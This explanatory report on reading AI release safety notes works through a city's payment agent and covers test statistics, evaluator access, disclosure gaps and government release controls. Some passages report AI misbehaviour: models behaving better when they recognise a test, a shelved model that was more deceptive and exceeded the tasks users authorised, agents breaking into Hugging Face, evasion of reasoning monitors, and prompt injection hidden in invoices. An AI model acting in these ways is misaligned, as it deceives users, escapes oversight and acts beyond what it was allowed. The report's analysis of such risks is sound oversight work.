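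Finally, the note should list the changes that would make it out of date. The EU Code requires the developer to update its report after further training, integration with new tools, a large change in use, or a serious incident or near miss. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. For the most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a changelog. The payment agent's list should also include changes to its permissions, credentials and spending limits.

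### How to report reliability

Suppose the vendor runs 3,000 test payments and all of them are correct. The natural sentence for the note is "no failures", but the true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of no failures in n runs = (1 − p)^n

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of n clean runs is 5 percent. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, the vendor would see a clean test less than one time in twenty.

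The city's risk under the 0.1 percent bound depends on what the vendor counted as a run. If each run was a single action, the bound allows two faulty actions a day among the agent's 2,000, each of which could cause a wrong payment. If each run was a whole invoice, the bound allows one wrong payment every five working days, or 50 a year. At $5,000 each, these would cost $250,000, which exceeds the city's tolerance of $150,000. So even on the more favorable reading, 3,000 payments without an error are not enough to show that the agent is acceptable.

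The 3/n rule works only when there are no failures. The table uses the standard Poisson bounds to extend it to a test of 10,000 invoices. The last two columns apply the upper bound to the city's 50,000 invoices a year.

| Failures in 10,000 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Wrong payments a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% | 15 | $75,000 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% | 24 | $120,000 |
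| 4 | 0.04% | 0.092% | 46 | $230,000 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% | 85 | $425,000 |

The city has already set aside $10,000 of its tolerance for diverted payments, which leaves room for 28 wrong payments a year. Only the first two rows meet that limit. The city estimated 20 double payments a year, a rate of 0.04 percent. An agent with that rate would be acceptable, but it would produce zero or one failure in 10,000 only about one time in eleven, so the test would usually fail to show that it meets the limit. Distinguishing 20 wrong payments a year from 28 takes more than 60,000 test invoices, more than the city receives in a year. Software can process that many, but it is harder to make them realistic and varied.

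The invoices have to be different because the formula assumes independent runs. If the vendor makes 3,000 invoices from 300 templates and the agent's failures depend entirely on the template, it has in effect run 300 tests, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. Kelly and colleagues provide some evidence on what kind of variety helps. A model that failed one task was only slightly more likely to fail a closely related one. Repeating the identical task was less informative, since on average about half of the shortfall in consistency came from tasks that a model got wrong on all six tries. Testing ten variants of an invoice is therefore probably more informative than running the same file ten times.

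The formula also assumes that real cases resemble the test cases, but that assumption fails when someone is attacking the agent. A thief can keep rewriting a letter until one version works, then send that version to every city using the product. The vendor should report results on forged requests separately, and not as a yearly rate.

*Humanity's First Exam* also shows how to report a perfect score. Most of the models solved at least one task at least once in each of the 136 groups. Kelly and colleagues reported this as 100 percent, with an interval from 97.3 to 100 percent. Their method is slightly more cautious than the 3/n rule, which would put the lower end at 97.8 percent.

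### Right once and right every time

An average success rate can also hide how reliably an agent does the same kind of task. Kelly and colleagues built their test to measure this, using 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in groups of four, an original and three variants with different names, order or layout. Each model tried each task six times.

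The usual score is the share of single tries that succeed. The stricter score estimates the chance that a model gets all four tasks in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model solves a task in five of six tries, its usual score on that task is 83 percent. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those tries avoid the failure, so its estimated chance of solving the task four times out of four is 33 percent.

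The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries but averaged 86 percent on the stricter consistency score. Differences between models were also larger on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency. A buyer comparing only single-try scores might reasonably have treated the two as close.

The vendor cannot calculate the stricter score from the ordinary one. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70 percent of groups. It scored 92.4 percent because its errors were concentrated in a few tasks. A buyer who can identify those tasks can keep them away from the agent, which is another reason to describe known failures in detail.

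These percentages don't predict how often an agent will mishandle an invoice. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that had made at least one model fail, which lowers the scores, and the models worked without tools in a single exchange. An agent taking ten actions per invoice has more chances to make an error but may also have more chances to notice one. People answered the original version of each task correctly 90.8 percent of the time. The matching comparison for the city is how often its clerks pay an invoice twice. If the finance office has never counted, it cannot tell whether the agent's rate of four in 10,000 is an improvement.

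### A note for the payment agent

The vendor in the example could fit its note on half a page. The figures below are invented. They match the city's earlier estimate of 20 double payments a year, so the expected loss is still $110,000, which is within tolerance. At the upper bound, the expected loss is $240,000, which exceeds the tolerance. The city can see from the note that its decision depends on the best estimate, and that it needs either more evidence or another safeguard against double payments.

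| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Payment agent 2.1, released 1 December 2026. Model version of 14 September 2026 at high reasoning effort; scaffold 5.3; one copy running |
| Tools | Reads invoices, purchase orders and supplier records; schedules payments; drafts changes to bank details |
| Intended use | Paying supplier invoices of up to $5,000 that match a purchase order, and preparing larger ones for a clerk |
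| Prohibited uses | Payroll and benefits (the agent's login cannot open them); foreign currencies (the contract forbids this, but the software does not block it) |
| Payment test | 10,000 different invoices, 3,000 of them scans, one run each, in a copy of the payment system with all limits on |
| Result | 4 double payments (0.04%; upper bound 0.092%) and no other wrong payments; 150 stops for a clerk |
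| Consistency | 500 further invoices, each in four versions run four times: all 16 runs correct for 498 |
| Forgery test | 300 forged requests to change bank details: the agent passed 45 to the approver as genuine (15%; upper bound 19%) and made no change without approval (upper bound 1%) |
| Safeguards | $5,000 limit per payment; a person approves every change of bank details. Nobody has measured how many forgeries approvers catch. There is no daily limit, so a fault could pay out $10 million in a day |
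| Known failures | Pays twice when a supplier resends an invoice under a new number |
| Residual risk | Per 50,000 invoices, about 20 double payments and possibly 46. The buyer must estimate diverted payments from its own approval process |
| Review | The vendor's staff ran the payment and consistency tests. An outside security firm ran the forgery test over two weeks for a fixed fee. No outsider checked the payment results |
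| New note | Before any change to the model, reasoning effort, scaffold, tools, permissions, credentials, limits or number of copies; after any diverted payment; after ten double payments in 10,000 invoices |

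## Checking a release safety note

The city's finance office now has the vendor's half-page note and the model developer's much longer system card. Both come from companies with something to sell, and the office cannot rerun their tests. It can still check what the tests covered, who ran them, whether the documents quantify the failures, whether the developer followed its own published rules, and what information is missing.

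### Agent or model

A test result applies to the payment agent only if the testers used its tools, permissions and scaffold. The reader should look for a description of these next to the results. If the document names only a model, the tests probably covered only the model.

Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products in their index: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They recorded 45 facts about each product, using public information available by the end of 2025 and correspondence with the developers, but ran no tests of their own. A case study in the same paper counts only two such cards, so whether a card is specific to an agent is evidently a matter of judgement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these four products and also train the models inside them. A smaller vendor that builds on one of those models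 may have only the model developer's card to show.

Some products leave part of the agent for the customer to build. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, customers fill in templates and decide which actions need approval. A vendor's safety note can't fully cover such an agent, so the customer has to test the finished version.

The note for the payment agent covers the agent, since it gives the scaffold version, the tools and the limits, but it describes only one running copy. If the city starts ten copies at the end of the financial year, it will be using a configuration that nobody tested.

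### Failures and their denominators

The reader should next look for the number of failures and the number of attempts. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Nine had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without safety results. A buyer could learn how often such an agent finishes a task, but not how often it does something harmful while doing it.

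Safety notes often give comparisons instead of counts. In the summary of its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions, such as unapproved transactions. This is useful to customers who already know how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves, but others have to find the underlying rate in the body of the card.

Suppose the city's vendor had written only that version 2.1 makes "60 percent fewer wrong payments" than version 2.0. The city can accept at most 28 a year, so it would also need to know how many version 2.0 made. If version 2.0 made 100 a year, version 2.1 would make 40, which would cost $200,000 and exceed the limit. If version 2.0 made 50, version 2.1 would make 20, which is acceptable.

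The vendor's actual note passes this check. The vendor reports 10,000 invoices, four double payments, no other wrong payments and 150 stops for a clerk, so the remaining 9,846 must have been correct. Readers should always do this subtraction, because if the categories do not add up to the total, the vendor has probably left out some runs, possibly those that reflect badly on the system.

### Who tested, with what access and for how long

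A developer can truthfully write that outsiders tested its model even if they had only three days and could only type questions into it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. The paper combines the first two into three levels.

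| Access level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Basics, such as the system prompt, the tools and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| 2 (grey-box) | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on their own data | Also how the developer ran its tests, on how many cases, and how well its filters work | A large jump in capability |
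| 3 (white-box) | Also view and change the model's internal state and inspect its safety filters directly | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Black-box testing can find dangerous abilities before release, particularly if the developer lets the evaluators switch off the filters. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on how good they are at prompting. Black-box testing is also unreliable for finding a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Evaluators with deeper access can look for such behaviour inside the model.

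Time is often the tightest limit on evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the more obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tests and cannot repeat the ones that go wrong. Extra information is also of little use to them if they have no time to read it. However, a long evaluation causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the reader should check that the version tested is the version on sale.

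Developers have reason to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the job is over. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and had support from Google, which has an interest in the findings. Charnock and colleagues accept that such risks exist but think developers can probably manage them with methods other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and supervised reading rooms. This seems right for most evaluations, but it is less clear for full white-box access to the most capable models, where one leak could let a thief copy the model.

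A developer can share some information while revealing almost no secrets. For example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. A yes-or-no statement like this gives readers more information than no statement would, though they still have to take the developer's word for it.

In the city's case, an outside security firm ran the forgery test over two weeks for a fixed fee, which is reasonable for 300 forged requests against a narrow agent. The payment and consistency tests are weaker evidence because the vendor's staff ran them and nobody else checked the results. The city could ask the vendor for a random sample of the 10,000 test invoices, with the agent's log for each, and have a clerk review them.

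Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, describes an approach in which developers choose their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get powers to verify it. The report concludes that California will have to strengthen its system of evaluators and assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a policy proposal by OpenAI, goes further, arguing that third-party audits and comparable transparency reports depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Illinois will require yearly audits from January 2028, which leaves about a year to train the auditors and agree on what they should measure.

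### When a model recognises a test

Even a long evaluation with deep access can mislead if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Models can detect tests from clues such as a company name nobody has heard of or an inbox containing only suspicious messages.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model recognises a share q of the test cases and never fails on those. On the rest, it fails at its true rate, p. Then:

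observed failure rate = (1 − q) × p

so the true rate is the observed rate divided by (1 − q). The payment agent passed 45 of 300 forged requests to the approver as genuine, a rate of 15 percent. If it recognised half of the forgeries as tests, the true rate is 30 percent. If the city had used the 15 percent to estimate diverted payments, this correction would double that part of its expected loss, from $10,000 to $20,000 a year. The city could tolerate that. At q = 90 percent, the formula gives a true rate of 150 percent, which is impossible, so recognition cannot have been that common if the other assumptions hold.

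A bigger test does not help, because adding cases only narrows the note's confidence intervals around the wrong number. A result with no failures is the hardest to interpret, because a safe model and a model that recognises every test case would both produce it.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested probably matters little for mistakes such as double payments, but it matters more for behaviour the model can turn on and off, such as deceiving its user. Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception may have partly reflected its awareness of being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers share full test transcripts, which would help outsiders judge whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, but a model may not write down everything that affects its output.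 OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that auditors need methods that go beyond reading this reasoning.

Readers of a safety note need to know how closely the test resembled ordinary work. A forged letter among 200 real invoices is a better test than 300 forged letters in a row. The vendor's note does not describe how the security firm presented its letters, so the city should ask.

### Whether the developer followed its own framework

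Large developers publish their safety frameworks separately from their system cards, and California requires them to follow what they publish. A reader can therefore compare the two documents. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, did this for several of OpenAI's releases in 2026 and accused the company of breaking the law.

The earlier accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal system for rating risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued this rating called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, which OpenAI did not appear to have. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range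 autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy, only proxies. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its risk tiers run from 1 to 3, with higher tiers for more dangerous abilities.

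The Midas Project made its second accusation in September, alleging that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving a tier for any of the four risks. The system cards also had no sections matching the four categories. The Midas Project stressed the missing assessment of loss of control. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

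OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had rated all of these models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project objected that this framework has no category for loss of control.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* supports part of the accusation. It says OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI also commits to documenting the results in a model report, which it treats as California's transparency report, and to publishing "details of these assessments" when a model launches. OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish the tier. For harmful manipulation there was no tier to publish, because the framework defines none and calls OpenAI's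 approach exploratory.

The omission matters more for some categories than others. For cyber offence, a reader can work out what is missing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing it along the way, if it has suitable tools and access. This closely matches the description of tier 3.

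The Astra card gives readers much less information about loss of control. It reports related evidence, such as tests of whether the model gets around controls, but the tiers are more specific. At tier 2, a model can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. If the city planned to supervise its agent by reading the log, it would need to know whether the underlying model had reached either tier.

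The Midas Project seems right that OpenAI left out something important. Whether the company broke the law is harder to judge, because it depends on whether "details" must include the tier and whether the alignment tests in the card count as a summary of the loss-of-control assessment.

No official has publicly settled this. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, as part of an investigation into the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

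California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, and its opening pages concern the break-in. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so the tiers could still come up in court. As of early December, the claim about them is still an allegation.

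In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while it trains and experiments with models, and that the agents in the July attack ran on experimental versions. A system card describes the model on sale, so it may reveal little about the risk from versions still in the laboratory. The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests, then learned of the attack from its victim. Even an investigator with legal powers may struggle to check such assurances. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

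In both disputes OpenAI defended itself by arguing about what its framework meant. This gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, because it is easier to catch them breaking precise ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, notes that the law lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California has to make. Until California decides, a reader should mark each sentence in the framework that commits the developer to do or publish something, then look for the matching entry in the card. If the framework has hardly any such sentences, compliance with it is weak evidence of safety.

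### What is missing

It is easy to overlook what a safety note leaves out. Staufer and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their list of questions before they read the documents. Eight of the 45 questions concerned safety. Across the 30 agents, that meant looking for 240 answers, and they found no public information for 135 of these.

| Type of agent | Safety answers with no public information | Share |
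|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow (13 agents) | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser (5 agents) | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat with tools (12 agents) | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All 30 agents | 135 of 240 | 56% |

Only 17 percent of all 1,350 answers were missing, so developers disclosed much less about safety than about their products in general. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety questions. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one. Twenty-three agents had no public information about third-party testing, and the index documents such testing for only three.

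The city's agent most resembles the enterprise products, where the gaps are largest. Vendors of these products tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, lists certifications and a penetration test, in which a security firm tries to break in, but gives neither the test's method nor its results. A certificate can be good evidence that the vendor protects customers' data, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the agent pays the wrong supplier.

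A missing answer does not prove that the vendor did no testing. Staufer and colleagues distinguished "none found" from confirmed absence, and they looked for tests of the agent rather than its model. They gave every company four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A buyer is better placed than a researcher to get an answer, since a vendor that ignores an academic's email may well reply to a customer who is about to sign.

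The figures are almost a year old. California's transparency law took effect the day after the index closed, but it applies only to frontier developers, and the large ones already published the most. It probably changed little about what enterprise vendors publish. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate study that scores model developers out of 100, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, but the scores give no reason to expect steady improvement.

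With a fixed list of questions, the city can find three gaps in its own vendor's note:

- **Stopping the agent.** The note does not explain how. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.
- **Logs.** The note does not describe what the agent records. For 12 of the 30 agents, the index found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach their limit.
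- **Hidden instructions.** The security firm tested forged requests from a supposed supplier. The note mentions no test of prompt injection, in which someone hides commands for the agent in material that it reads, such as white text on a white invoice.

The last gap is the most worrying, because the agent opens mail from strangers all day. In 2025 security researchers found several such weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that runs with very little supervision, including some that let a malicious web page give the agent commands. Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluation or third-party testing for Comet, so a customer who relied on public documents would have had no test results from which to learn of the risk.

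### Whether disclosure improves safety

Checking a release safety note is worthwhile only if disclosure leads someone to act differently. Customers may avoid the worse product, or a company may improve its product before it has to publish bad results. There is little direct evidence for either effect in AI, but other industries have published safety information for decades.

The best-known case is restaurant hygiene grading, which for years was a standard example of disclosure that worked. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post their health inspection letter grades in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Inspection scores rose, diners responded to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. Diners switching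 to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had also become cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the question with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors have to report. The effect on illness did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall from an unusual peak. They found the same fall in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. Grades could not have caused the fall in those counties, so they are a doubtful explanation for the fall in Los Angeles.

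Ho and colleagues' result undermines the claim that the grades reduced illness, though diners may still have valued the information. It also removes much of the best evidence that disclosure alone prevents harm. Restaurant grading was an unusually favourable setting for disclosure, because a government inspector assigned each grade and anyone could understand it at a glance. The city's note is the vendor's own account, and reading it requires some knowledge of statistics.

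Disclosure can also do harm when the discloser controls what goes into the score. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital or surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that providers responded partly by selecting healthier patients, and that outcomes worsened for sicker ones. An AI vendor can do something similar much more easily by testing its agent on clean, typed invoices. The buyer therefore has good reason to choose the test cases, or at least to insist on its own mix of scans and odd formats.

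The dispute over Los Angeles also shows how hard it will be to judge laws like California's. If serious incidents with AI agents become rarer in 2027, the reason may not be the new reports, because 2026 included the Hugging Face break-in and may turn out to be a peak, as the salmonella year was. AI incidents also have no equivalent of the hospital records that Ho and colleagues used to check the original claim. Cities could produce better evidence fairly cheaply if some received full notes for the same payment agent, others received only the brochure, and all counted wrong payments in the same way.

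## Setting conditions on a model's release

By the time the city reads a system card, the developer has already decided whether to release the model, who may use it, and which safeguards stay on. The city's vendor has to accept those conditions, which then apply to the city too. American developers used to set nearly all of these conditions alone. In June 2026 the federal government began setting some as well, without publishing its rules for doing so.

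### How a developer decides

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model could do, or could help a person do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is "high" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The state laws use much lower figures to define a catastrophe (more than 50 people or $1 billion). Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and its September 2025 framework includes one for harmful manipulation.

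No developer can test directly whether a model would help someone kill thousands of people. It has to use substitutes, such as hard questions for virologists or a mock company network to break into, and decide what score would mean that the threshold is close. It also needs a margin, because safeguards take time to build and models improve in the meantime. Google DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests for this reason, with an alert that should go off before a model reaches the threshold. A simple way to place the alert is:

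alert score = threshold score − gain per month × (months between tests + months to build safeguards)

Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place by the time a model scores 80 on its hacking test. Its models gain 5 points a month, it tests every two months, and the safeguards take four months to build. The score could rise 10 points between tests and another 20 while the developer builds the safeguards, so work on them should start at a score of 50. This calculation assumes steady progress. If a single training run adds 40 points, the new model may pass both 50 and 80 before the next test, and the developer has to withhold the model until the safeguards are ready.

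The safeguards are fairly standard. Filters block dangerous requests, staff watch for suspicious accounts, and the developer may vet the users of the riskiest abilities. The developer also has to protect the weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters. When the safeguards are ready, the developer tests them and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, most of which contain these parts, including some condition for halting deployment.

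The policies are weaker where they deal with competition. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy in February 2026 and softened an earlier commitment to pause training when its safeguards were not ready, partly on the grounds that a pause by one company achieves little if the others continue. That argument has some merit, but it means the conditions could be loosened during a race, when they would be needed most. Each company also makes the release decision itself. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they have published, but they can publish new ones.

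### One model, two releases

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through trusted access, in which a developer gives a model or an ability only to users it has vetted. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the company's threshold for novel biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for this threshold would give warning of a sudden jump.

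An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might split a model like this. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious cyberattack with the model's help, and the public version's filters stop 99 percent of those attempts.

| Release | People with access | Would-be attackers | Stopped by filters | Attackers who get help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, without filters | 100,000,000 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
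| Public, with filters | 100,000,000 | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Vetted organisations, without filters | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0% | 0.05 |

On these numbers, which leave out theft, the vetted version is safer than the public one even with no filters, because so few people can use it. If just two of the 100 attackers steal a login from a vetted organisation, the vetted version helps about two attackers and the public one helps one. A developer that runs a trusted access programme should therefore treat the security of its customers' accounts as at least as important as checking their motives.

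As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic set the conditions for both versions. It gave up little revenue, since it could still sell the model to everyone. Users bore most of the burden. If a hospital's security team wants to test its own network, Fable 5.2 may refuse to help, and the team then has to apply for Mythos 5.2 and wait. A small firm or a researcher without an employer may find it harder to qualify. The conditions probably don't affect the city's payment agent, because paying invoices doesn't involve hacking or biology.

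### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

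OpenAI set this condition itself, and as a result could not sell a model it had already trained. Customers had to wait until mid-November for GPT-6.2 Astra, between two and about six weeks longer than planned. Of the year's three cases, this one is the best evidence that a developer's own rules can stop a release. It is still a fairly easy case, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A company would find it harder to withhold a model that its customers liked and that endangered only other people.

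Outsiders would have struggled to predict the decision. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, as the Midas Project complained, and "company standards" could mean almost anything. A published pass mark for deception would be more useful to a vendor choosing a model to build on than the news that one model had failed.

### A preview at the government's request

OpenAI had intended to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, but instead gave a preview to a small group of partners and told the government which partners were taking part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that the government had asked for the limited preview after seeing the company's plans and the models' capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company was working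 with officials towards general availability. On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The government set the condition, and OpenAI accepted it. The delay was short, with only 12 days between the preview and the reported approval. Judging whether it reduced any risk would require knowing what officials tested and what the partners did with their early access. The wait was worthwhile if the partners found and repaired weaknesses in hospitals or power companies, but customers gained nothing from it if officials only needed time to decide.

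No formal process for such a review existed yet. President Trump had ordered one only on 2 June, and federal agencies had until August to design it.

### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks federal agencies to build a review process around hacking ability. It has these steps:

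1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials which models are "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

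The whole process is voluntary. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models.

The argument for a review of this kind is strong. If a model can find new flaws in software, banks and water companies that get access before criminals do can repair some of those flaws in time. Early access also gives agencies a chance to notice dangerous abilities that the developer missed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Government testers may know about attack methods that no company has seen, and unlike the developer, they don't lose sales if they find a problem. Keeping the benchmark secret also prevents the developer from training its model on the questions.

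The agencies may have enough time to test properly. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. The 30-day period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. A 90-day review would have been hard to fit into the industry's schedule. OpenAI released the full GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the review of one model could still have been running when the next was ready.

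But the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners then have the model to themselves. A city waiting for a better model could therefore wait well over a month. In a law firm's memo, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise customers to prepare for such delays.

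The order's narrow focus is a bigger limitation. The benchmark would miss a model that scores poorly at hacking but is good at deceiving its users or helping with a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short. Spies also have a reason to attack government systems that hold details of the most capable models.

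Levi and colleagues note that the order sets no penalty for not participating, but they expect non-participants to risk other disadvantages, such as weaker prospects for government contracts or for becoming trusted partners themselves. These risks could be enough to persuade a company that sells to the government to participate.

### The directive on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Such a ban can also explain why Americans lost access. A service open to anyone with an email address rarely knows its users' nationality, so Anthropic probably could not exclude every foreigner without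 closing the models to Americans too.

A condition on a model's release can protect the public and still harm a customer who has no warning of it. If the vendor had built the city's payment agent on Fable 5, the agent would have stopped, and clerks would have had to process 200 invoices a day by hand, worth about $5 million a week. Neither the city nor the vendor would have caused the failure. The vendor could have moved the agent to another model, but its safety note would then have described a product that no longer existed.

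The new order was not the legal basis for the directive. The order's promise not to create a licensing system covers only what its section on frontier models authorises, and does not affect the Commerce Department's existing export powers. The Center for American Progress therefore goes too far, as a reading of the text, when it calls the directive a stark contradiction of that promise. Its complaint is more convincing in practice, because a developer deciding in late June whether to join a voluntary scheme had just seen a competitor's products disappear from the market.

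### Licensing without published rules

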